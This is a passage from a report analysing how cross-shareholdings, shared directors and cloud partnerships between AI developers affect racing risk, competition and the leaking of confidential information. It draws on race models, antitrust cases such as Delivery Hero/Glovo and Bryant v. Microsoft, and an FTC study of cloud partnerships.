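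If developers value a donated dollar at 60 cents, a pledge of about 20% of the prize reduces the gap as much as mutual stakes of 13.4%. Bova and colleagues find that developers gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, because making each other careful then benefits them most. They also find that a well-designed clause, agreed before there is a clear leader, can in theory produce full safety and leave every developer better off.

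The weakness of a pledge is that the winner might not pay. A company with extremely large profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Shares have an advantage because the investor already owns them and does not need the winner to hand anything over. But a holder of non-voting shares cannot make the winner pay dividends or stop it from issuing more shares to others, and its ownership rights depend on the same courts that would enforce a pledge.

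### Newer models of the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but each developer wants to arrive before the others. In the main scenario, they race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that suited all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%.

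A developer in this model accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard (the risk of catastrophe added up over time) by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of this threshold, 7.5 points come from the contest for a commercial prize. Most of the rest arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates. When Gan cuts the prize's share of what the developers stand to gain from 50% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 48.7%.

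The developers in Gan's model own no part of each other, but stakes are easy to add to the equations. Suppose each developer values a dollar earned by either rival at 13.4 cents. Each then loses less when a rival wins the prize, so the contest adds 6.5 points instead of 7.5. A catastrophe would also destroy the value of the stakes, so each developer takes more of the danger it creates into account. Together these changes lower the threshold to 5.7 points. Judging by the cases that Gan reports, the chance of catastrophe would fall to a little under 60%.

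That is a much larger effect than in the older model, but the calculation requires all three developers to have stakes in both of the others. Gan's results for one developer acting alone suggest that a single stake would do far less. Even if one developer almost stops its research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, which achieves 27% of the risk reduction from a common rule. The 75% figure is also an assumption, which Gan takes from a published scenario. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains less of the racing, so narrowing the gap between winning and losing would probably help less.

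Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would voluntarily slow down. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes more likely as the leading company gets further ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, both racing is not a stable outcome. In between, the companies may either race or hold back together, depending on what each expects the other to do.

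Stakes might help in this middle range by making a lead less valuable. They could not help when the danger is low enough that both companies earn more by racing together than by slowing down together. The two companies earn the same as each other in both cases, so owning part of each other raises the payoffs from racing and from slowing down by the same proportion, and racing remains more profitable. Stakes also bring the companies' interests closer together but not necessarily closer to the public's, because the companies in the model care only about their own lost profits. A danger that they consider worth running could still be far too high for everyone else.

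Fudenberg and Koh also find that a joint slowdown is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress for longer, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. A link between companies that reveals unreleased models sooner might therefore support restraint, despite its risks for competition.

### Does the argument fit real stakes?

The main problem with relying on stakes to reduce racing is that the large ones are not mutual, since Anthropic owns no part of Google or Amazon. A stake also softens a loss for the investor only if the company it invested in wins. Google's shares in Anthropic don't soften a loss to OpenAI or xAI, so Google may have to race them just as hard as before.

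A developer that owns a stake in a rival may not be the one most tempted to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. Owning part of the leader might make falling behind less painful, but not for a trailing developer that has no stake.

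Profit is also only part of the value of winning. Founders may want to shape how the technology develops, or to be first, and a stake in a rival does little for either goal. If profit makes up half the value of winning, a 13.4% stake is worth 6.7% of that value. In the race between two teams, mutual stakes would then lower the risk from 50% to 46.4% instead of 42.3%.

The investment itself may add a competitor to the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a third team raises the risk from 50% to 66.7%. If all three teams then valued each other's success at 13.4% of their own, the risk would still be 61.5%. In Gan's model, going from two developers to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. So if a developer would have left the race without a rival's money, the extra competitor could easily raise the risk by more than the stake lowers it. If the developer could have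 raised the money elsewhere, the rival's investment did not add a competitor.

An investor that sells computing power has a further reason to want its rival to move quickly. Suppose Birch spends an extra $1 billion on computing from Alder and gets nothing useful from it. Birch's profit falls by $1 billion, so Alder's 13.4% stake loses $134 million. But if Alder earns a 30% margin on computing, it makes $300 million on the sale and gains $166 million overall. Alder gains from such wasteful spending whenever its margin on computing is higher than its percentage stake in Birch.

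If the spending produces a better model, Alder's shares in its rival also gain value, though Alder's own AI products may lose customers. Google is in this position because Anthropic has a large computing contract with it. Google's shares in Anthropic give it a reason to compete less hard with Anthropic, while its cloud business gives it a reason to help Anthropic train larger models sooner.

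## Do shared directors and investors weaken competition?

Shared directors probably do weaken competition, though the measured effects are modest. The best evidence comes from Italy, where banks charged less for loans after a law stopped them from sharing directors. Economists disagree about whether shared investors have a similar effect. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of AI developers, for which the evidence consists of visible rivalry and a lawsuit alleging that Microsoft held OpenAI back.

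### Italy's ban on shared bank directors

Companies that share directors may differ from other companies in many ways, so comparing their prices is weak evidence of what shared directors do. A law that forces directors off boards comes closer to an experiment, because the companies do not choose when the directors leave. Italy passed such a law for financial companies in 2011.

*Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking* (Barone, Schivardi and Sette, 2025) examines how interest rates on company loans changed after Italy banned interlocks between banks. Many Italian companies borrow from several banks at once, so the paper compares what different banks charged the same borrower. This helps separate the ban's effect from changes in the borrower's risk, which all its banks would notice. After the ban, rates at previously interlocked banks fell by 0.14 percentage points relative to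 rates at other banks, a difference of €1,400 a year on a €1 million loan.

The other results also suggest that competition increased. Rates fell further where the interlocked banks had a large joint market share, and so had more to gain from not competing. Rates also became more varied, as one would expect if the banks had stopped following each other's rates. Companies that borrowed heavily from these banks then expanded their investment, employment and sales.

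The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Barone and colleagues estimated a fall of 10 to 30 basis points in an earlier version of their paper. The ban also took effect during Italy's debt crisis, which may have affected interlocked banks differently from others. The estimate of 14 points may be too low, because the comparison misses any rate cuts that other banks made to keep customers. The ban may also not have worked fully. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the Italian interlocking ban* (2022) describes conflicting research on this, including studies that found interlocks became less common after the ban but did not disappear completely.

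### Shared directors at American companies

The main American study, by Geng, Hau and colleagues (2022), uses a legal change that made interlocks easier. A director who hears of a business opportunity in one company's boardroom is normally not allowed to take it to another company. According to the study, nine states have passed laws since 2000 that let companies waive this rule, which reduces the legal risk of sitting on several boards. Research-intensive companies then began to share more directors with others in their industry.

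*On the Purpose of New Board Overlap Enabled by Corporate Opportunity Waivers* (Geng, Hau and Michaely, 2026) reports that profits and operating margins rose at the companies with new shared directors. These companies also invested less and developed products that differed more from their competitors'. Customers may like the variety, but they have fewer close substitutes.

Companies might also earn more because a shared director gives good advice. *The Effect of Board Overlap on Firm Behavior* (Geng, Hau and colleagues, 2021) tested this by comparing two ways a link can form. Alder may recruit one of Birch's directors, which changes Alder's board, or one of Alder's existing directors may join Birch's board, which leaves Alder's unchanged. Profits rose equally in both cases, so better directors cannot be the explanation. But the test does not rule out learning, because Alder's existing director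 may bring useful lessons back from Birch. The waivers may also have affected profits in ways unrelated to shared directors, for example by making it easier for an investor to back competing companies.

Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas, in *Do board connections between product market peers impede competition?*, compared companies that formed new links with similar companies that did not. In a direct link, the two competitors share a director. In an indirect link, they are connected through the board of a third company. A summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) gives the changes over the following three years, based on 1,493 new direct links and 4,085 indirect ones:

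| Change relative to similar companies | Direct link | Indirect link |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | +0.8 percentage points | +0.4 |
| Operating margin | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Return on assets | +0.9 | +0.6 |

If a company with a 40% gross margin raised that margin by 0.8 points entirely through higher prices, its prices would rise by about 1.4%. Supermarket barcode data also show higher consumer prices after new links. Gopalan and colleagues warn that none of this proves causation, since a company may form a link when its profits would have risen anyway. However, the closest competitors' profits rose too. If a new director had only improved how one company was run, its competitors would normally have lost business. The indirect links are a problem for the law because Section 8 applies only when someone serves both competitors.

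*When corporate boards overlap, companies lose their edge* (Virginia Tech, 2025) describes a study of more than 4,800 public companies from 1990 to 2019. In industries with many overlapping directors, companies had lower returns, weaker patents and more similar products, which the researchers attribute to information leaking between boards. Geng and colleagues instead found higher profits and less similar products, so the evidence is mixed on whether companies benefit. In both studies, companies with shared directors innovated less, whether because they faced less competition or because their ideas leaked.

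### Do shared directors lead to cartels?

Competition can weaken without an agreement between companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation* (2025) suggests that a shared director makes a competitor's next move easier to predict. If Ms Ortiz knows that Birch has no plans to cut its prices, she can tell Alder's board that Alder need not hurry to cut its own. The same article mentions a 2009 FTC investigation of technology companies, which suggested that shared directors had helped coordinate the hiring of engineers.

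Evidence on outright cartels is much thinner. Networks of shared directors helped hold together several known cartels, including the international uranium and diamond cartels. But *Interlocking directorates and collusion* (Buch-Hansen, 2014), which checked whether linked companies in Europe colluded while they were linked or afterwards, noted that nobody had systematically examined known cartels in this way before. Such a comparison can include only cartels that the authorities caught, so if shared directors help a cartel stay hidden, the companies with the most effective links will be missing from the data.

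### The dispute over airline shareholders

Research on common ownership has mostly concerned large fund managers, which own shares in nearly every big company. In *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu used the modified concentration index to estimate that tickets on the average American airline route cost 3% to 7% more than they would if the airlines had separate owners. They also examined BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to air travel. Prices rose more on the routes where the deal increased common ownership.

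Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone challenged this result in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). An airline that dominates a route can charge more regardless of who owns it. Market shares also enter the modified index, so prices and the index may rise together even if ownership has no effect. When Dennis and colleagues separated the parts of the index, the link with prices came from market shares, not ownership or control.

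The criticism is serious enough to make the 3% to 7% figure a poor guide to the effects of common ownership. Fund managers might influence fares through directors, but *Do Institutional Directors Matter?*, by Geng, Hau and colleagues, found that institutional investors have very few board seats for the amount of stock they own.

Neither side's results about airlines apply directly to Amazon's or Google's stake in Anthropic, because Amazon and Google set their own prices, while BlackRock can influence fares only by pressing the airlines' managers.

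### Venture capital and start-ups

Unlike fund managers, venture investors often decide whether a company gets more money. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023), Li, Liu and Taylor followed individual drug projects. When one start-up made progress, venture firms that had backed both it and a lagging competitor tended to hold back the competitor's project, withhold funding or steer its research elsewhere.

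This saves the cost of developing the same drug twice. But if both drugs would have worked, patients lose a second treatment and the lower prices it might have brought.

Eldar and Grennan's *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (2024) studied the same state waivers as Geng and colleagues but reached a more favourable conclusion. After the waivers, venture firms invested more within a single industry and shared more directors among their companies. These start-ups raised more money, failed less often and were more likely to end in a successful sale or listing. Most of the benefit seemed to come from investors' directors who served on several start-up boards.

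Both findings can be true, because a venture firm can help most of its companies while stopping a few projects that would compete with its best ones. But a start-up's success is not a measure of competition, since a company that faces less competition also finds it easier to survive and raise money. Eldar and Grennan's outcomes do not include what customers paid.

Among AI developers, the drug result probably matters most for young companies that depend on a few investors. A venture firm with a director at each of two small laboratories might well advise the weaker one to work on something else.

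### Delivery Hero and Glovo

The clearest case of a minority stake helping a cartel comes from food delivery. On 17 July 2018 the German company Delivery Hero bought a non-controlling stake in its Spanish competitor Glovo. The stake was initially about 15%, according to the law firm Hengeler Mueller, and further rounds raised it to 37.4%. In July 2022 Delivery Hero took control by raising its stake to 80.9%. Neither the minority investment nor the takeover fell under the EU's merger rules.

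The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025) describes how the cooperation grew:

- **July 2018:** The shareholders' agreements barred the two companies from hiring each other's managers and other key staff, with no end date.
- **September 2018:** The companies began to exchange sensitive information, including current and planned prices, capacity, costs, sales forecasts and strategy.
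- **October 2018:** They agreed not to approach any of each other's employees. This agreement did not cover delivery riders.
- **January 2020:** They began to divide up Europe. Each stayed out of countries where the other operated, they coordinated their entry into new ones, and they used acquisitions to remove the remaining overlaps.

Delivery Hero had the right to appoint a member of Glovo's board (Taylor Wessing, *Two firsts for the EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission said Delivery Hero's shareholding in Glovo gave it access to sensitive information and a way "to influence decision-making processes in Glovo" (quoted in Paul, Weiss, *EU imposes fines for market sharing, no-poach restrictions and information sharing*). The two companies eventually aligned their business strategies.

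The Commission fined Delivery Hero €223.3 million and Glovo €105.7 million, according to Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *Antitrust risk of no-poach arrangements and minority shareholdings*. A cap of 10% of its worldwide turnover lowered Glovo's fine. Both companies admitted taking part and received a 10% reduction for settling.

The Commission stressed that owning part of a competitor is not in itself illegal under EU law. The stake did not make collusion automatic either. Through most of 2019 the companies exchanged much less information because they disagreed about where each should expand, even though Delivery Hero still owned its shares. Companies also form cartels without owning any part of each other, so this case cannot show how much a stake increases the likelihood of a cartel. But the first no-hire clauses were in the shareholders' agreements, which shows that an investment contract can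 contain an illegal agreement from the first day.

### What carries over to AI

Amazon and Google are more likely to influence Anthropic through their computing contracts than through their shares, which are non-voting and, unlike Delivery Hero's stake in Glovo, do not give either company a board seat.

A no-hire clause would be easier to copy because it requires neither votes nor a board seat. Outsiders cannot see it unless the contract becomes public. AI developers compete for a small number of researchers and pay them very well, so an agreement not to hire each other's staff could save them a lot of money. There is no public evidence of such an agreement between an AI developer and its investors.

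The Italian result is harder to apply to AI developers. Loans are fairly standard, and a bank that stops competing charges a higher rate. AI models improve so quickly that weaker competition might instead delay releases or reduce research. It might also lead developers to specialise, with one concentrating on coding and another on video, as Geng and colleagues' results would suggest. Such specialisation would be hard to distinguish from ordinary business strategy, since a small developer often has good reasons to avoid its competitors' strongest products.

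A link between two developers also matters less if their customers can easily switch to a third. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek set off a price war with cheap models. As long as such competitors remain, two linked developers that raise prices together will lose many customers.

### Did Microsoft hold back OpenAI?

The most detailed allegation of harm in AI concerns computing power. In October 2025, eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in federal court in California (*Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2025). They allege that OpenAI had to buy all its computing power from Microsoft, and that Microsoft restricted the supply while it prepared a competing assistant, Copilot. They say this left OpenAI with less to sell, so subscribers got a slower and more limited service for their money.

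The plaintiffs call a series of events in 2025 a natural experiment. In February OpenAI limited its new GPT-4.5 model to customers paying $200 a month, and in March it restricted how many images users could make. Sam Altman blamed a shortage of chips both times. In June Microsoft let OpenAI buy computing power from Google. OpenAI then cut the price it charged software developers by about 80% and released several new products over the next few months.

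This evidence is weak because it involves a single company at a time when prices were falling across the industry. A general shortage of chips would also have forced OpenAI to ration its service, whatever Microsoft intended. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI charged 136 to 200 times as much as its competitors during the price war, but models differ in quality, so comparing prices by quantity alone can mislead. The subscription price did not fall, and one plaintiff who subscribed in February 2023 was still paying $20 a month in October 2025. The plaintiffs reply that they should have received a better service for the same price.

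Restricting OpenAI may not have been profitable for Microsoft. The plaintiffs put OpenAI's share of the American consumer market in July 2025 at 82.65% and Microsoft's at 4.59%. If customers leaving ChatGPT had spread across the other services in proportion to market share, about 26% would have gone to Copilot. A second set of market shares in the complaint gives about 36%. If each customer was equally profitable for either company, and Microsoft's interest in OpenAI was worth the 27% it owned in spring 2026, then for every dollar of profit OpenAI lost, Microsoft would have gained 26 to 36 cents through Copilot and lost 27 cents through its stake. Microsoft would also have lost its profit on the computing power it didn't sell to OpenAI, unless another customer bought it.

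The plaintiffs accept that Microsoft stood to gain from OpenAI's growth, but argue that it gave up those long-term profits to stop OpenAI from surpassing Copilot. This is possible, since a company may accept a loss now to protect its position later, but proving it requires evidence about what Microsoft's managers wanted. If the plaintiffs are right, Microsoft could use the supply contract to hold OpenAI back even though its stake gave it a reason to help. Making Microsoft sell its shares would then have made the problem worse by removing that reason.

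Microsoft said the allegations lacked both facts and economic sense (Riley 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). At a hearing in April 2026, it argued that any injury to subscribers was indirect and speculative (Miller 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). The judge later refused to send the dispute to private arbitration but threw out the antitrust claim (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). The dismissal does not settle whether Microsoft restricted the supply, because no trial has tested the evidence.

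### Why visible rivalry proves little

AI developers cut prices, release new models within weeks of each other and sue one another. This is strong evidence against a market-wide cartel, which would have little reason to let prices fall so fast. It is much weaker evidence against a small reduction in competition between two particular companies.

Suppose better chips and methods reduce the competitive price of some AI task from $10 to $2. Under the earlier assumptions about diversion and margins, Alder's 13.4% stake in Birch might raise Alder's price by about 0.8%. Customers would pay $2.02 instead of $2.00, but would still see the price fall by about 80%. A delay would be just as hard to notice, because the public wouldn't know that a model Alder released in March would otherwise have come out in January.

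Public disagreement between companies that share directors or investors doesn't rule out weakened competition. Delivery Hero and Glovo disagreed about expansion for most of 2019, then divided European markets between themselves in January 2020.

The links may also have increased competition. Money from Amazon and Google may have let Anthropic train better models than it could otherwise have afforded, which would have put more pressure on OpenAI.

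Barone and colleagues could measure the effect of shared directors because some Italian banks had none and the law changed on a known date. The AI market offers fewer such opportunities. One may be the April 2026 agreement in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). Economists could check whether the two companies have competed harder since then. They could also check whether Google discounts Gemini less for customers considering Claude than for those considering ChatGPT. But with so few developers, and with prices and quality changing so quickly, either study could easily miss an effect as small as the one in Italy.

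## Do shared directors and investors leak secrets?

Confidential information does pass through links between competing companies, but in AI the developer agreed to most of the documented transfers. Cloud companies that invested in Anthropic and OpenAI gained access to technology and financial data under their contracts. The best-known case of a director keeping an outsider informed, that of Shivon Zilis at OpenAI, seems to have involved business plans rather than technology. It is much harder to show that such information helped one company and harmed another, and the main evidence concerns makers of surgical devices.

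### What could leak, and who sees it

Some secrets are much easier to share than others. A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its outputs. A board has no use for them, and nobody can pass them on in conversation, because a trillion weights stored at two bytes each fill two terabytes.

A research insight may fit in one sentence. Suppose Alder spends $50 million on a new training method and discovers that it stops working on large models. If Ms Ortiz tells Birch's board, Birch can avoid spending as much to learn the same thing. Alder will probably never find out, because she didn't need to share any files.

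| | Director | Board observer | Investor without a seat | Cloud partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business plans | Yes | Usually | Only with information rights | Partly, through orders and sales |
| Research directions | In outline | In outline | Rarely | Often, from computing needs |
| Training methods | Seldom in detail | Seldom, and the contract may exclude them | No | Under some contracts |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | If managers report them | If the board papers include them | Only if published | Not normally |
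| Model weights | No | No | No | Often on its machines, though its staff may have no access |

These are the likely positions, and a contract can change them. A director could ask to see more, because Delaware courts interpret a director's right to information very broadly. But directors mostly rely on what managers show them, and few could understand a training method in detail. A cloud partner's engineers could understand one, and some regularly work with the developer's staff.

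Directors may know more than a cloud partner about a model's dangerous capabilities. A board that has to approve a release needs to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon, but a cloud partner can rent out computers without that information.

### Surgical-device start-ups that shared an investor

*Exposed* (Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues, 2015) studied whether start-ups suffer when their investor also backs a competitor. It followed all 147 venture-backed American start-ups that were founded between 1986 and 2007 and made devices for minimally invasive surgery, which uses small incisions. Start-ups counted as competitors if they worked mainly in the same medical field, such as cardiology. Two competitors counted as linked if the same venture firm had funded both in the previous three years. The outcome was how many of a start-up's devices the Food and Drug Administration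 approved each year, since companies need that approval to sell a device in the United States.

In a given year, 53% of the start-ups had at least one link to a competitor. Start-ups with one link introduced 30% fewer products than those with none, after adjusting for age, funding, patents and medical field. By the same formula, a second link reduces approvals by only another 5%.

The effect depended on which company the investor favoured:

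| Position of the start-up | Change in approvals with a first link |
|---|---|
| The investor funded it in fewer rounds than its competitors | −55% |
| The investor funded it in more rounds than its competitors | About zero |
| It was farther from the investor than its competitors | −56% |
| It was nearer to the investor than its competitors | +21% |

We would expect this pattern if investors pass information from companies they care less about to their favourites. Start-ups that took the investor's money before their competitors did also had 34% fewer approvals. Pahnke and colleagues suggest that the founders of these start-ups speak more freely because they don't expect the investor to back a competitor later. This result was weaker than the others and disappeared when the researchers tested all their explanations together.

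A first link did more harm when the shared investors had a better reputation. It reduced approvals by 35% when they scored 25 out of 100 for reputation, and by almost 80% when they scored 75. The researchers had expected the opposite, because investors with a good reputation have more to lose if founders accuse them of leaking.

Fewer approvals do not prove a leak. An investor that loses interest in a start-up may stop helping it, as venture firms did with lagging drug projects. That would also explain why start-ups fared much worse when the investor had funded their competitors in more rounds. The researchers controlled for each start-up's total funding, but they could not measure how much advice and attention it received.

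Patent citations are more direct evidence that knowledge moved. After competitors came to share an investor, they cited each other's patents about four times as often. For linked companies that did not compete, citations rose a little less than threefold. But patents are public, so the investor may only have made the companies more aware of each other. In a stricter comparison of matched start-ups before and after links formed, the linked ones again introduced fewer products, but the result was only marginally significant.

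The researchers also interviewed 30 people in the industry. One expert told them, "What is being leaked is product design and regulatory information". The venture capitalists they interviewed all agreed that some firms back competing companies, but denied that their own firms did. In the data, 133 of 751 venture investors had backed competing companies.

A leak that hurts one company may help another, judging by the 21% gain for nearby start-ups. Pahnke, Kim and colleagues argue in *Bankers or Brokers?* (2018) that venture investors contribute to technological progress by coordinating knowledge among the companies they fund. A leak can therefore be unfair to the company that loses its secret without slowing the industry. Leaks may still discourage research if founders expect competitors to get the results without doing the work.

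The results probably apply best to small AI laboratories that depend on one or two venture firms. Venture firms rarely sign confidentiality agreements with founders, and a young company can hardly stop its investor from backing someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI have far more bargaining power, and most investors in their recent rounds bought tiny stakes. Secrets are more likely to leak through their cloud partners.

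### What cloud partners learn

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to hand over documents. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives the staff's findings on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff removed many names and details to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which company a finding concerns.

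More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, in some cases with the right to test or sell it. The documents mention model specifications, development methods and ways of testing and deploying models. One cloud company called its partnerships a "bridge until our own model is competitive". Another wrote that by working with a developer it could learn the "art" of refining models more quickly.

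Employees carried some of this knowledge between companies. At least one partnership allowed employees to join teams at the other company and spend most of their time there. One company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology. This transfer is hard to limit because an engineer who has spent a year improving another company's models will return to their own company remembering what worked.

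The cloud companies also received commercial information. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the companies to share financial and performance data. One cloud company thought its partnership would give it a "multi-year crystal ball" into the computing needs of future AI. If a developer orders enough chips to train a model ten times as large as its last one, its supplier learns of the plan long before the public does.

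A cloud partner may also have a say in a developer's decisions. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. In one case, the developer effectively could not release a model through its own service before the partner's cloud offered it. The partner would therefore have to know about each release in time to prepare for it, even if it planned to release a competing model the same month.

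In return, developers received benefits including engineering help, large discounts on computing power, and new customers through the cloud companies' marketplaces. A developer may reasonably decide that these benefits are worth losing some secrets.

The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or establish that a cloud company had used confidential information to take customers from its partner. The contracts and internal documents show what a company could see and what it hoped to learn, but to demonstrate harm, someone would have to trace a particular feature or price back to the partner's information. One respondent did write about the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

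The findings are also getting old, because the companies supplied documents only until September 2024 and have since changed several agreements. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, called the study's significance uncertain under the Trump administration.

Much of this access comes from supplying computing power and selling models, not from owning shares. A cloud company that runs a marketplace can see which models its customers use, including models from developers it has never invested in. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in mid-2024. A cloud company forced to sell its shares in a developer would therefore keep much of its access to information.

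### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic wrote in its final prospectus that sales through the cloud marketplaces give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" (quoted by Lichtenberg). It also warned that what these companies learn about its operations could help their own competing products.

The cloud companies also handle customers' payments. Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article on an earlier draft of the prospectus. According to the draft, seeing Anthropic's prices and terms might affect how the cloud companies allocate computing power and how hard they promote its models.

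Suppose Alder runs such a marketplace and a bank uses it to buy $2 million of Birch's services a year. Alder knows who the customer is, what it pays and perhaps when its contract ends. Alder's sales team could offer the bank a competing model for $1.8 million just before the bank renews its contract. Alder would not need Birch's source code, a seat on Birch's board or any Birch shares to do this, though a contract might forbid its sales team from using the data.

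Anthropic's warning does not show that Amazon or Google has done this, but the visibility is part of how the marketplaces work.

### Shivon Zilis and OpenAI

Shivon Zilis was a director of OpenAI from 2020 to 2023, according to Fortune (2026). She had worked as a venture capitalist and is now an executive at Neuralink, one of Elon Musk's companies. In 2021 she had twins with Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018. The births became public in 2022, while she was still a director.

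Zilis testified on 6 May 2026, the seventh day of the trial in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Local News Matters (2026)). The record contains private messages, sworn testimony and claims by OpenAI's lawyers, and these deserve different weight.

The messages show that Musk wanted information and Zilis offered to help. According to the website AI Directory, she asked him in February 2018 whether to stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or to distance herself. Musk told her to stay "close and friendly", and said he planned to bring several OpenAI employees to Tesla. She became a director two years later, so this exchange does not show what she did in that role. The court also saw emails in which she told Musk about internal discussions of fundraising and leadership. AI Directory gives no dates for these emails.

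Musk testified that he "wanted to know what's going on". Zilis said that passing information to him was "certainly not" part of her job while she was on the board (California Insider). OpenAI's lawyers tried to show that her messages contradicted her earlier sworn statements.

OpenAI's lawyers portrayed Zilis as an ally who kept working for Musk from inside the company, and alleged that she helped him with plans to hire its employees for a competing AI venture. They also pointed to messages that appeared to show her telling Musk about OpenAI's decisions while she was a director, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI was defending itself against Musk, so it had an obvious reason to present her conduct in the worst light.

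In *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*, Gold concludes from the evidence that Zilis in effect served as a go-between for OpenAI's leaders and Musk, up to the time he founded xAI in 2023. If the leaders also used her to reach Musk, they may have approved some of what she told him, and a director who passes on a message with the company's consent is not leaking it.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that a person close to OpenAI kept Musk informed about its business. There is weaker evidence about how much she, as a director, told him without permission. The news reports mention fundraising, leadership and hiring, but not training methods or model weights.

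The ban on interlocks would not have helped OpenAI here, because Neuralink does not train large general-purpose models, Zilis's closest tie to Musk was personal, and Musk did not yet have a competing AI developer during most of her time on the board. OpenAI's main protection was her duty of loyalty, which is hard to enforce when the company does not know about the relationship.

### OpenAI's rule for investors who back rivals

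OpenAI has also tried to limit what information investors can pass to its competitors. Sam Altman said under oath in Musk's lawsuit that investors lose access to OpenAI's confidential information if they make more than a passive investment in a competitor.

Suppose Heron owns part of Alder and receives its product plans every quarter. If a rule made Alder stop sending the plans once Heron took a board seat at Birch, Heron would still know what was in the plans it had already read. That knowledge matters less in AI than in slower industries, because a plan for the next model may be out of date within a year. But knowing which training methods fail could stay useful for longer.

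The rule also depends on what "passive" means. A fund that buys 0.1% of a competitor and has no contact with its managers is clearly passive. Amazon is harder to classify because it owns non-voting shares in Anthropic but also supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells its models. If OpenAI treated that investment as passive, the rule would not cover one of the investors with the most use for the information. If OpenAI did not, Amazon could lose the information it receives as a shareholder but might still learn a great deal as a supplier.

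Such a rule can also weaken competition. Investors who want to keep their access to OpenAI's information may decide not to take an active role at a smaller competitor. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also deprive the competitor of their advice.

### Staff, copying and theft

Competitors can learn from each other without sharing a director or investor, most obviously by hiring each other's people. FTC staff describe three deals in 2024 after which the head of an AI start-up took a senior job at a cloud company. Inflection's chief executive went to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, Adept's went to Amazon, and Character.AI's returned to Google, where he became one of three people leading work on its Gemini model.

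The start-ups agreed to these deals, so the deals were not leaks, but they show how much companies value knowledge that people carry in their heads. Someone who has trained a large model knows which experiments failed, how to fix common problems and which colleagues are worth hiring. A director who attends a few meetings a year will rarely learn as much, but can still tell a competitor whom to approach, as OpenAI's lawyers accused Zilis of doing.

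A competitor can also train its own model on a better model's answers. This copies some of the better model's behaviour without revealing its weights or how its developer trained it. Anyone who can use a model can collect its answers, although the developer may forbid this in its terms and block accounts that ask for too many.

A cloud partner may face fewer obstacles. At least one cloud company in the FTC study had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. It wrote that the data "could both accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge the value of high-quality training data. The study does not show how much the resulting models improved.

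Theft is the most dangerous route because it can provide the model's weights. Someone with a copy can run the model without paying the developer and can try to undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A shared director is of little use to a thief. The cloud partnership matters more because the security of a model that runs on a partner's machines depends on those machines and the people who maintain them.

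For AI developers, the best-documented routes for confidential information are contracts with cloud partners and the movement of senior staff. The Zilis messages are evidence that business information can also pass through a personal tie to a director, though the parties dispute what she did on the board. A venture firm could also carry a training method from one AI developer to another, and the surgical-device study makes this more plausible. The transfer of model weights through a board seat is possible in theory but very unlikely.

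### When more people know about a dangerous capability

A leaked price mainly hurts the company that set it, but a leak about a dangerous capability can also hurt people unconnected to either company.

Suppose 20 people know that Alder's unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, and each has a 1% chance per year of revealing it through carelessness, bribery or a hacked phone. If these risks are independent, the chance that someone reveals it within a year is 18%. If readers of board papers, investors' staff and a cloud partner's engineers bring the number to 40, the chance rises to 33%. The 1% figure is invented, and real risks differ greatly between people, but the total risk grows quickly as more people know, even when everyone is fairly careful.

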